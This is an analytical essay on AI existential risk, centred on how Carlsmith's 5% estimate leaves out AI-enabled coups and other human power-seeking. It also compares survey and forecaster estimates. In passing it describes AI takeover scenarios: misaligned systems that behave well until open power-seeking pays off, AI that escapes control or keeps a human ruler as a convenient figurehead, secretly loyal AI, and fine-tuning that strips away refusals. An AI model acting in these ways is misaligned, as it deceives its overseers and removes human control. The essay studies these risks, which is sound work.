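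Davidson's argument is a better reason to take the risk seriously than any of these numbers. He ranks AI-enabled coups second only to AI takeover. He puts them ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and the people who do have few resources, whereas plenty of people want more power and some of them already run the governments and companies that will control the most capable AI.

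### Could the regime last, and could it rule the world?

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary seizure of power from a lasting one. In *PowerBench*'s (2026) summary, extreme concentration has three parts: a few people acquire power, everyone else loses it, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. Coup research focuses most on acquisition, but a claim of existential risk depends mainly on entrenchment.

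A dictatorship backed by AI might be permanent because AI could remove the usual causes of collapse. When a dictator dies, his followers can fight over who comes next, but Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could preserve his goals and pursue them far into the future, so the regime might continue even without an heir. Allies can defect, but a ruler could replace them with AI. The public could strike or revolt, but strikes would do little damage if machines did the work, and robots would break up protests when soldiers might refuse.

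AI would also make it cheaper to find dissidents before they could organise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the money and labour a state needs for mass surveillance. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or minerals become less accountable to their citizens.

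No regime has lasted forever, though many founders expected theirs to. This is evidence that a regime built on AI would also end, but it is weaker than it seems because all past regimes needed people. The generals in Ghana gave up power because they couldn't govern alone, and a ruler with enough capable AI might not have that problem.

A regime that ran on AI would have its own weaknesses. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* points out that AI depends on centralised infrastructure that is vulnerable to attack, so power could become more fragile as it became more concentrated. The ruler would also have to trust that his AI stayed loyal through every upgrade for as long as the regime lasted, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for even one upgrade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.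 Anyone who claims that it would lead to either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why every means of correcting it fails. Davidson and colleagues answer much of this for the first few years after a coup, when the ruler might face strikes, protests and disloyal officials, but their answer is mostly conjecture over centuries.

A permanent dictatorship in one country would leave most of humanity's future open. On AXRP, Davidson considered how much harm a coup would do if one cared only about the very long term, including who eventually settles space. A dictator in a weak country would probably control little or none of space, so the loss would be small by that measure, though terrible for the people living there. He thinks existing autocracies such as China and Russia are at very large risk of a leader using AI to gain complete control, but he considers the United States the most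 important case because it leads in AI.

Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would use that lead to dominate everyone else. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and many Americans feel friendly toward other countries. A dictator could force the companies to charge foreigners as much as possible and could use the country's military lead however he liked.

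It is uncertain whether a leader who used AI to seize power in one country could conquer the world. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with superintelligent AI could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy, and that the AI itself might end up at the top if it escaped control. Superintelligent AI might find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence without gaps, but they also report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such attempts. They add that other analysts expect spies to steal any advantage before it becomes decisive. If nuclear deterrence survives, a coup in Washington or Beijing might lead to a very unpleasant balance of power rather than a world government.

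### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

In what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards preferring an AI dictator to a human one, though most people would probably prefer the human, who at least shares some of their interests. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful and kind, and can watch its behaviour much more closely than anyone can watch a child's. He therefore expects a typical AI to meet human moral standards better than a typical person does.

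AI could have better values than people on average and still produce worse dictators, because its values are harder to predict. A typical AI would not take over the world, so Davidson compares the AIs that would seize power with the people who would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moral scores follow bell curves, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI. If only those with scores below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

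Davidson draws a graph with the same shape but doesn't fully trust it. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects the law and other people's control. Developers might teach an AI to value human happiness but fail to teach it that respect. The people most willing to take over the world are likely to be unusually callous, and some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

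His biggest worry about his argument is that future training may differ. Developers increasingly train AI on automatically scored tasks, where it is rewarded for finishing the job and not for being nice. An AI driven to finish tasks rather than to be nice might fill the future with activity of almost no value to anyone.

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, one reader objected that neural networks often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, which almost no competent person wants. A second reader answered that past conquerors needed other people, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first replied that most human desires involve other people, if only to have them cower in fear, and doubted that machines would satisfy a tyrant. The second expected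 AI to be better company than people.

The same exchange produced the best argument for preferring the human dictator. If some people survive under a tyrant, they or their descendants may eventually get a better world, whereas extinction permanently removes that possibility. This is convincing only if the dictatorship can end, because survivors of a permanent one don't have that possibility either. So the argument gives at least as much reason to doubt that a human takeover would be an existential catastrophe as to think it would be the milder of two.

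Another commenter thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, Davidson may be right that even an AI that took over would have fairly good values. If it is hard, AI takeover becomes more likely and worse. Davidson's case relies heavily on the good behaviour of chatbots from around 2024, and he concedes that their successors may differ. That is too little evidence to say confidently whether AI or human takeover would be worse, but it is enough to reject the assumption that a human ruler would obviously be better.

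### How the definition decides what counts

People who agree on exactly what a dictator would do could still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, depending on how they read "potential" in Ord's definition. If potential means the best future still available, no dictator destroys it, because the dictator could always choose that future. But a bad enough dictator can ruin humanity's potential if the word means the futures that could realistically happen.

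| Outcome | Existential if "potential" means the best future still available? | Existential if it means what could realistically happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent dictatorship in one small country | No | No |
| A world dictatorship that falls after a century | No | Probably not |
| A permanent world ruler who lets people flourish | No | Probably not |
| A permanent world ruler who keeps almost everyone poor and powerless | No | Yes |

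The first reading gives the same answer in every row, so it is a poor guide to what people fear about tyranny. On the second reading, the answer depends heavily on the ruler's character and on how much one values self-government. In the third row, people lead good lives but can never again decide anything important. Someone who thinks freedom is a large part of a future's value could reasonably change that row's answer to yes.

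Carlsmith's 95% for his sixth premise assumes that misaligned AI disempowered humanity, so a human takeover would need a separate estimate. Readers who expect a dictator to preserve much of what people value would choose a lower probability, while Davidson's arguments would support one as high or higher. Nobody has a good reason to put the probability at zero, so total AI risk should include at least some human takeovers.

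### People who want AI to replace or rule humanity

A developer might also build AI to take humanity's place, without wanting power for himself. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He expected them to support people for a while and then go their own way, as grown children do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

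Their view is closer to a claim about inheritance. If minds greater than ours can exist, keeping them subservient just because they are not human would be a kind of prejudice. Neither of them proposed a violent takeover, and someone could hold this view and still oppose any system that took power by force. But a developer who was less patient, or who thought people would never step aside willingly, could use the same reasoning to justify building such a system.

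Ord's definition is compatible with part of Moravec's and Sutton's hope. Because it counts new kinds of moral agent as part of humanity, a future in which they flourished might fulfil humanity's potential even if no biological humans remained. But a future full of machines that felt and valued nothing would be a complete loss. Nobody can yet tell which of these futures a given AI would produce, and a developer who felt sure could destroy everything of value while believing they were passing it on. Killing or displacing people against their will would also be terribly wrong, whatever came afterwards.

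Some people want AI to govern humanity rather than replace it. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who has long worried about AI risk admitted to muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. The commenter had asked the model about serving as a "guardian" in a new world government for a fixed term, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. The guardian's rule would not be an existential catastrophe, or even a takeover, if humanity could vote it out. But an AI that controlled the army and the vote count could refuse to leave when its term ended.

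## What the exclusion does to the calculation

The first two premises of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* apply equally to power-seeking by a would-be dictator and by a misaligned AI, since both require someone to build APS systems. The exclusion begins with the third premise. Carlsmith states the premises in the introduction and again, more explicitly, where he gives their probabilities.

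| Premise | Wording in the introduction | Wording beside the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Systems seek power "in unintended ways (because of problems with their objectives)" | Systems are "practically PS-misaligned" |
| 4 | They do so "in unintended and high-impact ways" | They do so "in misaligned and high-impact ways" |
| 5 | "Some of this power-seeking" grows until it disempowers humanity | "Some of this misaligned power-seeking" does |
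| 6 | "This disempowerment" is an existential catastrophe | The "permanent and unintentional disempowerment of humans" very likely is |

The word "this" limits the fifth premise to the kind of power-seeking described in the fourth. If an army of loyal robots disempowered everyone on a ruler's orders, it would produce the result the fifth premise describes, but the premise would still be false because the robots' power-seeking would be of a different kind.

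Intended power-seeking therefore adds nothing to the product, however likely it is. Suppose everyone knew that if aligned AI turned out to be easy to build, some chief executive would use it to enslave humanity. None of the six values would have to change, so the product would still be 5.1%.

Expecting a coup could even lower the risk estimate. If a dictator conquered the world in 2040 and banned all AI but his own, misaligned AI might have fewer chances to take over by 2070. A careful forecaster who expected this would assign lower probabilities to the later premises, so the estimate would fall even though the future looked worse.

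### Footnotes 176 and 182

Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for "power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit all the premises above". Two of his footnotes make clear that these don't include a coup by loyal robots, though the phrase seems to cover one.

Footnote 176 gives examples of what he does mean, all of which involve misaligned power-seeking. They belong to the risk he set out to estimate, and the product of the premises' probabilities omits them only because one premise or another is slightly too narrow. Including them brings the figure to between 6% and 7%. He calls the addition "especially unprincipled" and says differences this small are in the noise anyway.

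In footnote 182 he leaves out every scenario that doesn't centre on misaligned power-seeking, including those in which AI empowers "human actors in the wrong ways". He adds nothing for them because they are outside his question, so readers can't infer from the omission how likely he thinks they are. More careful thought about the same event could close the gap in footnote 176, but closing the one in footnote 182 would require a separate forecast.

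Footnote 182 also excludes misalignment that causes an existential catastrophe without power-seeking, so the 5% is incomplete even as an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. The estimate also only covers the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise it.

### Where the other 95% goes

Carlsmith's appendix puts the chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report" at 95%. Someone who hears that AI has a 5% chance of ruining the future will naturally read the 95% more broadly, as the chance that it won't. The appendix also lists the probability that each premise is false if the earlier ones are true: 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%.

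Multiplying each of these by the probability that all the earlier premises are true gives the probability that the premise is the first to fail. These probabilities add up to the 95%. For the third premise, the result is 60% of 52%, or 31.2%. The values are from 2021. The last column repeats the calculation with the first two premises set to 100%.

| First false premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability | If premises 1 and 2 are certain |
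|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APS systems remain impossible or too expensive | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | People could build them but have no strong incentive to | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | People want APS systems, and safe ones are not much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 31.2% | 60% |
| 4 | Safe ones are much harder to build, but misaligned power-seeking does less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% | 14% |
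| 5 | Misaligned AI does at least that much damage but does not disempower humanity | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| 6 | Misaligned AI disempowers humanity, but the future keeps most of its value | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | Misaligned power-seeking causes an existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 9.9% |

Several of these rows include futures that could still go badly. In the first, APS systems could still arrive in 2071. The fourth could include misaligned AI that is still behaving well, since Carlsmith expects that a system with long-term aims might do so for years after its release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. The fifth includes worlds in which people contain the damage, but also some in which they share power with misaligned systems they can't get rid of. He calls that situation "quite dire" and doubts that it would be stable.

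A human takeover could happen in most of the rows. Even if nobody had built an APS system, a ruler might take over using surveillance software and simple drones. If the second premise were false, collections of specialised systems would handle most tasks. That might suit a dictator well, because weapons with no objectives of their own are unlikely to turn on him. In the fifth row, a trillion dollars of damage might persuade a frightened public to give its leaders emergency control of all advanced AI, and the leaders might keep it.

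The third row has the most room for intended power-seeking because it covers worlds in which people can build capable systems, have strong reasons to, and face no great difficulty in making them do what their designers intend. Carlsmith says he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of his premises was false. In another footnote, he says he would feel "substantially better" if people learned to align AI with the intentions of a single designer or group. Both reactions make sense for someone worried about misaligned AI, but someone worried about coups should find the same news much less reassuring, because a plotter's AI would probably obey him.

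But parts of the third row would be little use to a plotter. The premise compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people still want. It can therefore be false because safe systems are easy to build, or because unsafe ones fail their tests so obviously that nobody wants them. In the second case, there may be few capable systems of either kind. Carlsmith also says that whether a system seeks power depends partly on its circumstances, including physical constraints and monitoring. A plotter who put a constrained system in charge of an army would remove those constraints, and might discover that it had behaved well only because of them.

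### What one more branch would add

Let r be the share of the third row that ends in an existential catastrophe caused by intended power-seeking. If the other rows contain no such catastrophes, the total rises by 0.312r. With r at 10%, it rises by 3.1 percentage points, from 5.1% to 8.3%. All the figures here that depend on r illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk.

The closest thing to an estimate of r is the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% for a dictatorship under a chief executive, which would bring the total to between 5.8% and 11.4%. The team's scenario resembles the third row because it assumes that developers solve alignment in time. But its dictator presides over peace and prosperity, so some of the outcomes the team counts might not be existential catastrophes, which would lower r. The range also leaves out dictatorships under presidents or groups of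 plotters, and including them would raise r.

Counting intended power-seeking in only one row keeps the total low. If 10% of the whole 95% ended in a catastrophe caused by intended power-seeking, the total would be 14.6%. That 10% is probably too high for worlds without APS systems, but the example shows how much the total depends on which worlds are assumed to carry this risk.

The first premise has also become much easier to believe since 2021. Carlsmith invited readers who disagreed with his 65% to substitute their own forecasts. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. According to *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by the forecasting company FutureSearch,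 he and a colleague had become more cautious during 2025 and then reversed course. An APS system needs more than programming skill, but 2070 is four decades after these dates. As for the second premise, companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it is worth redoing the calculation with both premises at 100%.

If the first two premises are certain, the inside figure, the part of the risk that Carlsmith's premises cover, rises to 9.9%. The third row rises to 60%, so with r still at 10%, intended power-seeking adds 6 points, for a total of 15.9%. Carlsmith's figure still leaves out just under two-fifths of the total, because the change multiplies both parts by the same factor.

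If APS systems arrive around 2030, however, Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise may be too low. One of his reasons for hope about that premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and researchers will have had much less. Raising the 40% to 60%, with the first two premises still certain, gives an inside figure of 14.8%. The probability in the third row falls to 40%, and that row contributes 4 points. So fast progress in AI increases both risks, but if it also makes alignment harder, more of the total comes from misaligned AI.

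### Adding risks that may overlap

The rows of the table are easy to add because every possible future belongs to exactly one of them. Separate estimates of AI takeover and human takeover may count some of the same futures. If M is an existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking and I is one from intended power-seeking, then

P(M or I) = P(M) + P(I) − P(M and I).

The last term subtracts the cases that both estimates include, so that they are counted only once. Suppose one forecaster gives M a probability of 10%, another gives I a probability of 6%, and 2 percentage points of each estimate cover the same futures. The total is then 10% + 6% − 2% = 14%.

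Forecasters rarely publish the overlap, but a reader can still find limits for the total. It must be at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is greater). In this example, the total is between 10% and 16%. It is 10% if every catastrophe in the second estimate is also in the first, and 16% if none is.

The two risks aren't independent. Both become more likely if people build very capable AI, which raises the overlap between them. Difficulty with alignment makes M more likely and probably makes I less likely, which probably lowers the overlap. Nobody knows which influence is stronger, so the total could be above or below the 15.4% that would follow if the risks were independent and the overlap were 10% of 6%, or 0.6 points.

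Counting each future by whichever catastrophe comes first avoids the subtraction, because only one can be first:

P(M or I) = P(M first) + P(I first).

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of I in futures without M, as the AI Futures Project roughly does. Multiplying that by the probability that M doesn't happen, then adding P(M), gives the probability that M or I happens. Neither method works if the two forecasters use different dates, or if one counts every dictatorship and the other counts only permanent ones.

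### When a coup turns into an AI takeover

Whether a human takeover or an AI takeover came first can be hard to say. In an online discussion of AI-enabled coups, Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, imagines a leader who seizes power and believes he is in charge. His AI systems are almost certain to prevail in the end, but they keep him for the time being because he is convenient for international politics. Whether this counts as an AI takeover or a human takeover is a matter of definition. The choice changes how the total risk is divided between the two, but not the total.

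People might not realize at the time that the AI's loyalty was in question. The AI Futures Project points out that even a chief executive who ordered a coup can't tell whether his AI is loyal or exploiting him if he can't inspect its goals.

Finnveden expects most successful human takeovers to happen in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover. Plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily use people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the plan. A coup attempt would therefore give misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI hands power to the plotters anyway, that is strong evidence that alignment is going well, so AI takeover was probably already unlikely.

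If Finnveden is right, nearly all of P(I) should be added to the total, since there is little overlap to subtract. His argument also supports placing intended power-seeking in the third row of the table, where aligned AI is comparatively easy to build. He adds that a successful coup might lower the remaining risk of AI takeover, because it would end the race between companies in that country and might also end the international race.

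Another participant in the discussion doubted both points. Reckless competition between countries could continue after the coup. And a misaligned AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States with human help might hand power to a human leader only temporarily, because people could remain useful to it while it gathered more power. Finnveden accepted that the first objection would hold if the international race were very close, and answered the second with his point about definitions.

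The objection about waiting seems strong for a coup soon after AI becomes capable of carrying one out, when the AI still needs people to run factories and deal with foreign governments. It is weaker once a regime has replaced most of its people with AI, because a misaligned system would then have little reason to wait.

Human power-seeking can also add to Carlsmith's own figure. Someone plotting a coup might train an AI to conceal its loyalties, rush it into the army, and follow plans he doesn't fully understand. If the AI was misaligned and took over during the attempt, the estimate would include the catastrophe, even though a person created the opportunity. In explaining his fourth premise, Carlsmith says that developers vary widely in caution and social responsibility, and people planning a coup would presumably be among the least cautious. So preventing coups might lower the 5.1% as well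 as the risk outside it, though nobody has worked out by how much.

### Why easier alignment might raise the other risk

The sum of the two risks also depends on how reducing one affects the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that blocking one route to catastrophe can reduce the risk from that route, but that a claim about the overall risk also requires checking the alternative routes. Misuse is one such route, and according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, many current alignment methods plausibly make it easier.

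The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that alignment makes misuse easier more or less by definition, since a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a definition can't settle the matter, because the danger depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with only one group puts everyone outside that group at risk, but there are no such outsiders if it is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally.

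Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to take over but not obedient enough to help a dictator. An AI that is still dangerous by itself could also follow orders well enough for a single catastrophic misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its owner's at one moment, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as the owner's do. A coup plotter would much prefer dynamic alignment, because a coup takes many steps and his plans will change along the way. Static alignment helps him less, but it may turn into misalignment as his goals move away from the AI's. They are not sure which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow any instruction seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it to match a fixed set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

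Their positive case comes from how the techniques work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. Companies use the ratings to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but somebody else could use the same method with different ratings. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method where a model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledges that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can also undo much of a model's resistance to harmful requests.

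How thoroughly someone can misuse alignment techniques depends on their access to the model. Ordinary users can try to prompt it into misbehaving, and some services let customers train it further. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering patterns in its internal activity, requires access that normally only the developer has. The developer's staff can therefore misuse these techniques most thoroughly, as can any executive or government able to coerce them. These people are also best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup.

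This argument might fail if an AI had the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a highly capable agent with that goal would probably succeed most of the time, but they doubt that developers will build one. Customers don't want an assistant that refuses to do what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI that people can correct, and whoever can correct an AI can also redirect it. A developer could also try to instil the goal and only partly succeed. The resulting AI might be controllable enough to be useful to a plotter, but not refuse reliably enough to stop them.

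The argument shows that a tradeoff is plausible, though not how large it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques in a young field, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their idea of misuse also includes terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, which isn't intended power-seeking. Misuse by developers and those who control them is the most relevant to Carlsmith's exclusion, but it is also where access to the model gives the least protection.

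The AI Futures Project gives a political reason to expect a similar tradeoff. If alignment is so difficult that developers can solve it only during a slowdown coordinated by the government, officials will probably watch AI companies closely, making it harder for a chief executive to plot a coup. This scrutiny does less to prevent a coup by the officials themselves, who would have gained more control over the technology.

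Besides the audits and monitoring that Davidson favours, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that less racing between developers, independent assessments before release and clear legal liability would reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. They are less sure about publishing model weights. Publication lets more people misuse a model, but keeping the weights private concentrates power.

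A country where someone could stage an AI-enabled coup has probably neglected the security and audits that would also have caught misaligned AI. This neglect may therefore make the risks of a coup and of misaligned AI high in the same futures, even if technical progress on alignment moves them in opposite directions.

### A worked example

Suppose research makes alignment easier, so that the third premise falls from 40% to 20% and Carlsmith's other values stay the same. The inside figure halves, from 5.1% to 2.6%. But the third row of the table, in which alignment isn't a large handicap, grows from 31.2% to 41.6%. If a tenth of that row ends in an existential catastrophe from intended power-seeking, the total falls only from 8.3% to 6.7%.

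| Illustrative value of r | Total with premise 3 at 40% | Total with premise 3 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 17.6% | 19.2% |

The research halves Carlsmith's figure, but its effect on the total risk depends on r. If r is 10%, the total falls by less than a fifth, and if r is above about 25%, the total rises.

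That threshold comes from the last three premises. If the third premise is true, the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking is 65% × 40% × 95%, or 24.7%. If it is false, the chance of one from intended power-seeking is r. Research that makes the third premise false replaces a 24.7% risk with a risk of r, so it lowers the overall risk only if r is smaller. Making the first two premises certain would not change the threshold.

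The example is simplified. It places every intended catastrophe in the third row and every misaligned one inside Carlsmith's premises, so it ignores both his extra point or two and any overlap. It leaves out all the other ways AI could ruin the future. It also assumes that the research does not change r, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung question.

If the techniques that made AI safer also made it a better tool for plotters, r might rise. An increase from 10% to about 14% would cancel the benefit of halving the third premise and leave the total at 8.3%. If the research also produced audits that could find secret loyalties, r might instead fall to 5%, and the total would be 4.6%.

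The 25% threshold is probably too low, because coups could also happen in worlds where alignment is hard. Under Carlsmith's values, about three-quarters of those worlds avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If 10% of these then suffered an intended catastrophe, the threshold would rise to about 32%. If coups were as likely in these worlds as in worlds where alignment is easy, making alignment easier would lower the total for any r below 100%.

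## Whether other published estimates count intended power-seeking

Several well-known estimates of AI risk are close to Carlsmith's 5%, or to the figure of over 10% that replaced it. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he listed the public estimates most salient to him in 2021. Toby Ord had estimated 10% by 2100, a survey of AI researchers had found a median of 5% with no end date, and a 2008 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had put extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 at 5%.

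If a ruler ordered loyal AI to seize power over the whole world, and his regime kept nearly everyone poor and powerless forever, Carlsmith's estimate would exclude this catastrophe because the AI's designers wanted it to seek power. Some other estimates would include it, some would exclude it for a different reason, and some are worded too ambiguously to tell.

### Ord's list of dangers

Ord's figure comes from a table in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives the probability that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. That period is about twenty years longer than Carlsmith's comment suggests.

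| Danger | Ord's probability |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |

The ruler probably belongs under "other human-caused risks", because the book discusses inescapable dystopias separately from unaligned AI. The word "unaligned" doesn't quite settle this, since Ord is concerned with AI that doesn't share human values, and someone could say that of a tyrant's AI. If the ruler does belong in that row, Ord's estimate for this kind of catastrophe can be at most 2%, the figure for the whole row, which also covers other dangers.

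AI could also contribute to catastrophes in other rows of Ord's table. If a terrorist designed a virus with an AI's help, the resulting pandemic would count as an engineered pandemic. Ord's 10% therefore leaves out some of the risk from AI, and readers can't work out the total because the table doesn't show how much of each row depends on AI.

### What the people deploying the AI wanted

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the same online discussion that Carlsmith's 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that there would be no such disaster, which seemed far too high to him. He also thought public writing about AI tended to understate what researchers believed. One of his examples was a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence at 1% to 10%. Carlsmith doubted Bensinger's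 account of researchers' views, and Bensinger ran a survey in May 2021.

Rob Bensinger sent his 2021 survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, FHI, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, and 44 replied. He asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question had an end date.

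The question about deployment excludes the ruler, because his AI does what he wants. But read literally, it includes one kind of human takeover that Carlsmith leaves out, a coup by secretly loyal robots, because the robots act against the army that deployed them.

The replies suggest that people read the question in different ways. One respondent answered 56%, taking it to mean AI doing things that are bad for the future. This respondent noted that the people deploying AI may have bad intentions themselves, and gave only 38% on the literal reading. Another answered 96%, but thought there was a large chance that the people deploying AI wouldn't care what happened. That answer would fall to about 85% if "unintended" excluded catastrophes they hadn't cared about preventing. Both changes are larger than Carlsmith's whole estimate.

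The question about safety research could count a human takeover if better technical work would have prevented it. One respondent, who answered 10% to this question and 5% to the deployment question, explained that an enormous technical effort might also fix coordination failures, and gave resistance to authoritarianism as an example.

Bensinger surveyed only people who already worked on AI risk, so his medians are weak evidence of wider opinion. Even this group was less worried than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the survey's claim about safety research. Of the 19 respondents closest to that description, 11 did so.

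### Extinction, disempowerment and control

AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed many more researchers. Its *Scenarios and supporting arguments* summarises a large survey as showing that the median machine learning researcher gives a 5–10% chance of extinction from human-level AI, depending on the question.

The 5% in Carlsmith's comment comes from the 2016 survey. Respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then estimated the probability of various long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%. A permanent world tyranny would surely be extremely bad, whoever was in charge, so this question covers AI that seizes power for a human ruler as intended.

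The 2022 and 2023 surveys included more direct questions about catastrophe. In both years, the median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. For a separate question about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, the median was 10% in both years.

It is unclear whether the question about AI advances includes the ruler. He has disempowered nearly everybody, but because he is human, the human species may not have lost power. The control question probably excludes him, because a human does control his AI. The British government made a similar distinction for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, separating misuse by bad actors from loss of control over advanced systems, according to Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023).

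The control question also has the higher median, although it should not, because any catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI is also one caused by AI advances and can't be more probable. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if mentioning control can double the median when it ought to lower it, we can infer very little from a five-point gap between two surveys.

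Many respondents had probably not thought much about these distinctions. In a separate survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. AI Impacts itself distinguishes AI that takes control of the future from AI that "empowers bad human actors", and thinks the arguments for the latter raise its probability, "but not massively". It correctly lists the survey result as evidence that doesn't point to any specific scenario.

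Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part when AI Impacts invited him and about 20,000 others. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions assumed machines would eventually outperform people at everything, and that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that such answers aren't directly comparable with an estimate like Carlsmith's, which allows for the possibility that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. But the assumption is much less controversial now than it was in 2016.

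A survey can also avoid probabilities. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI. Karanam's answer to the title question is "our survey suggests not". This is consistent with a 5% median, since someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about existing problems.

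Specialist forecasters have given much lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these estimates include a ruler who uses AI to seize power only if he kills almost everyone.

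### Other people's numbers for Carlsmith's premises

Shah's 4% is much easier to compare with Carlsmith's 5% because Shah used the same premises and date. So did the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess the report. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with the highest from Nate Soares of MIRI.

The Alignment Newsletter summarises Soares's reasons. He expects powerful AI sooner than Carlsmith does, and doesn't think people will solve alignment in time. He also doubts that misaligned AI will do trillions of dollars of damage without going on to cause an existential catastrophe, because only AI within a narrow range of ability could do the damage but not cause the catastrophe. Even if such damage did come first as a warning, he thinks people would keep deploying risky systems, much as Covid-19 didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

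Soares's point about damage applies most directly to the fifth premise, which Carlsmith put at 40%. Someone who agreed with Soares might say 80%, which would double the total to 10.3% if nothing else changed. Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment also estimated the probabilities of the premises, and their total was lower than Carlsmith's.

All of these figures exclude intended power-seeking, because the premises do. The disagreement is therefore about misaligned AI, not about what to count. The highest total is almost four million times the lowest, so it would be odd to treat similar answers to other questions as a consensus.

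### Counting the ways to survive

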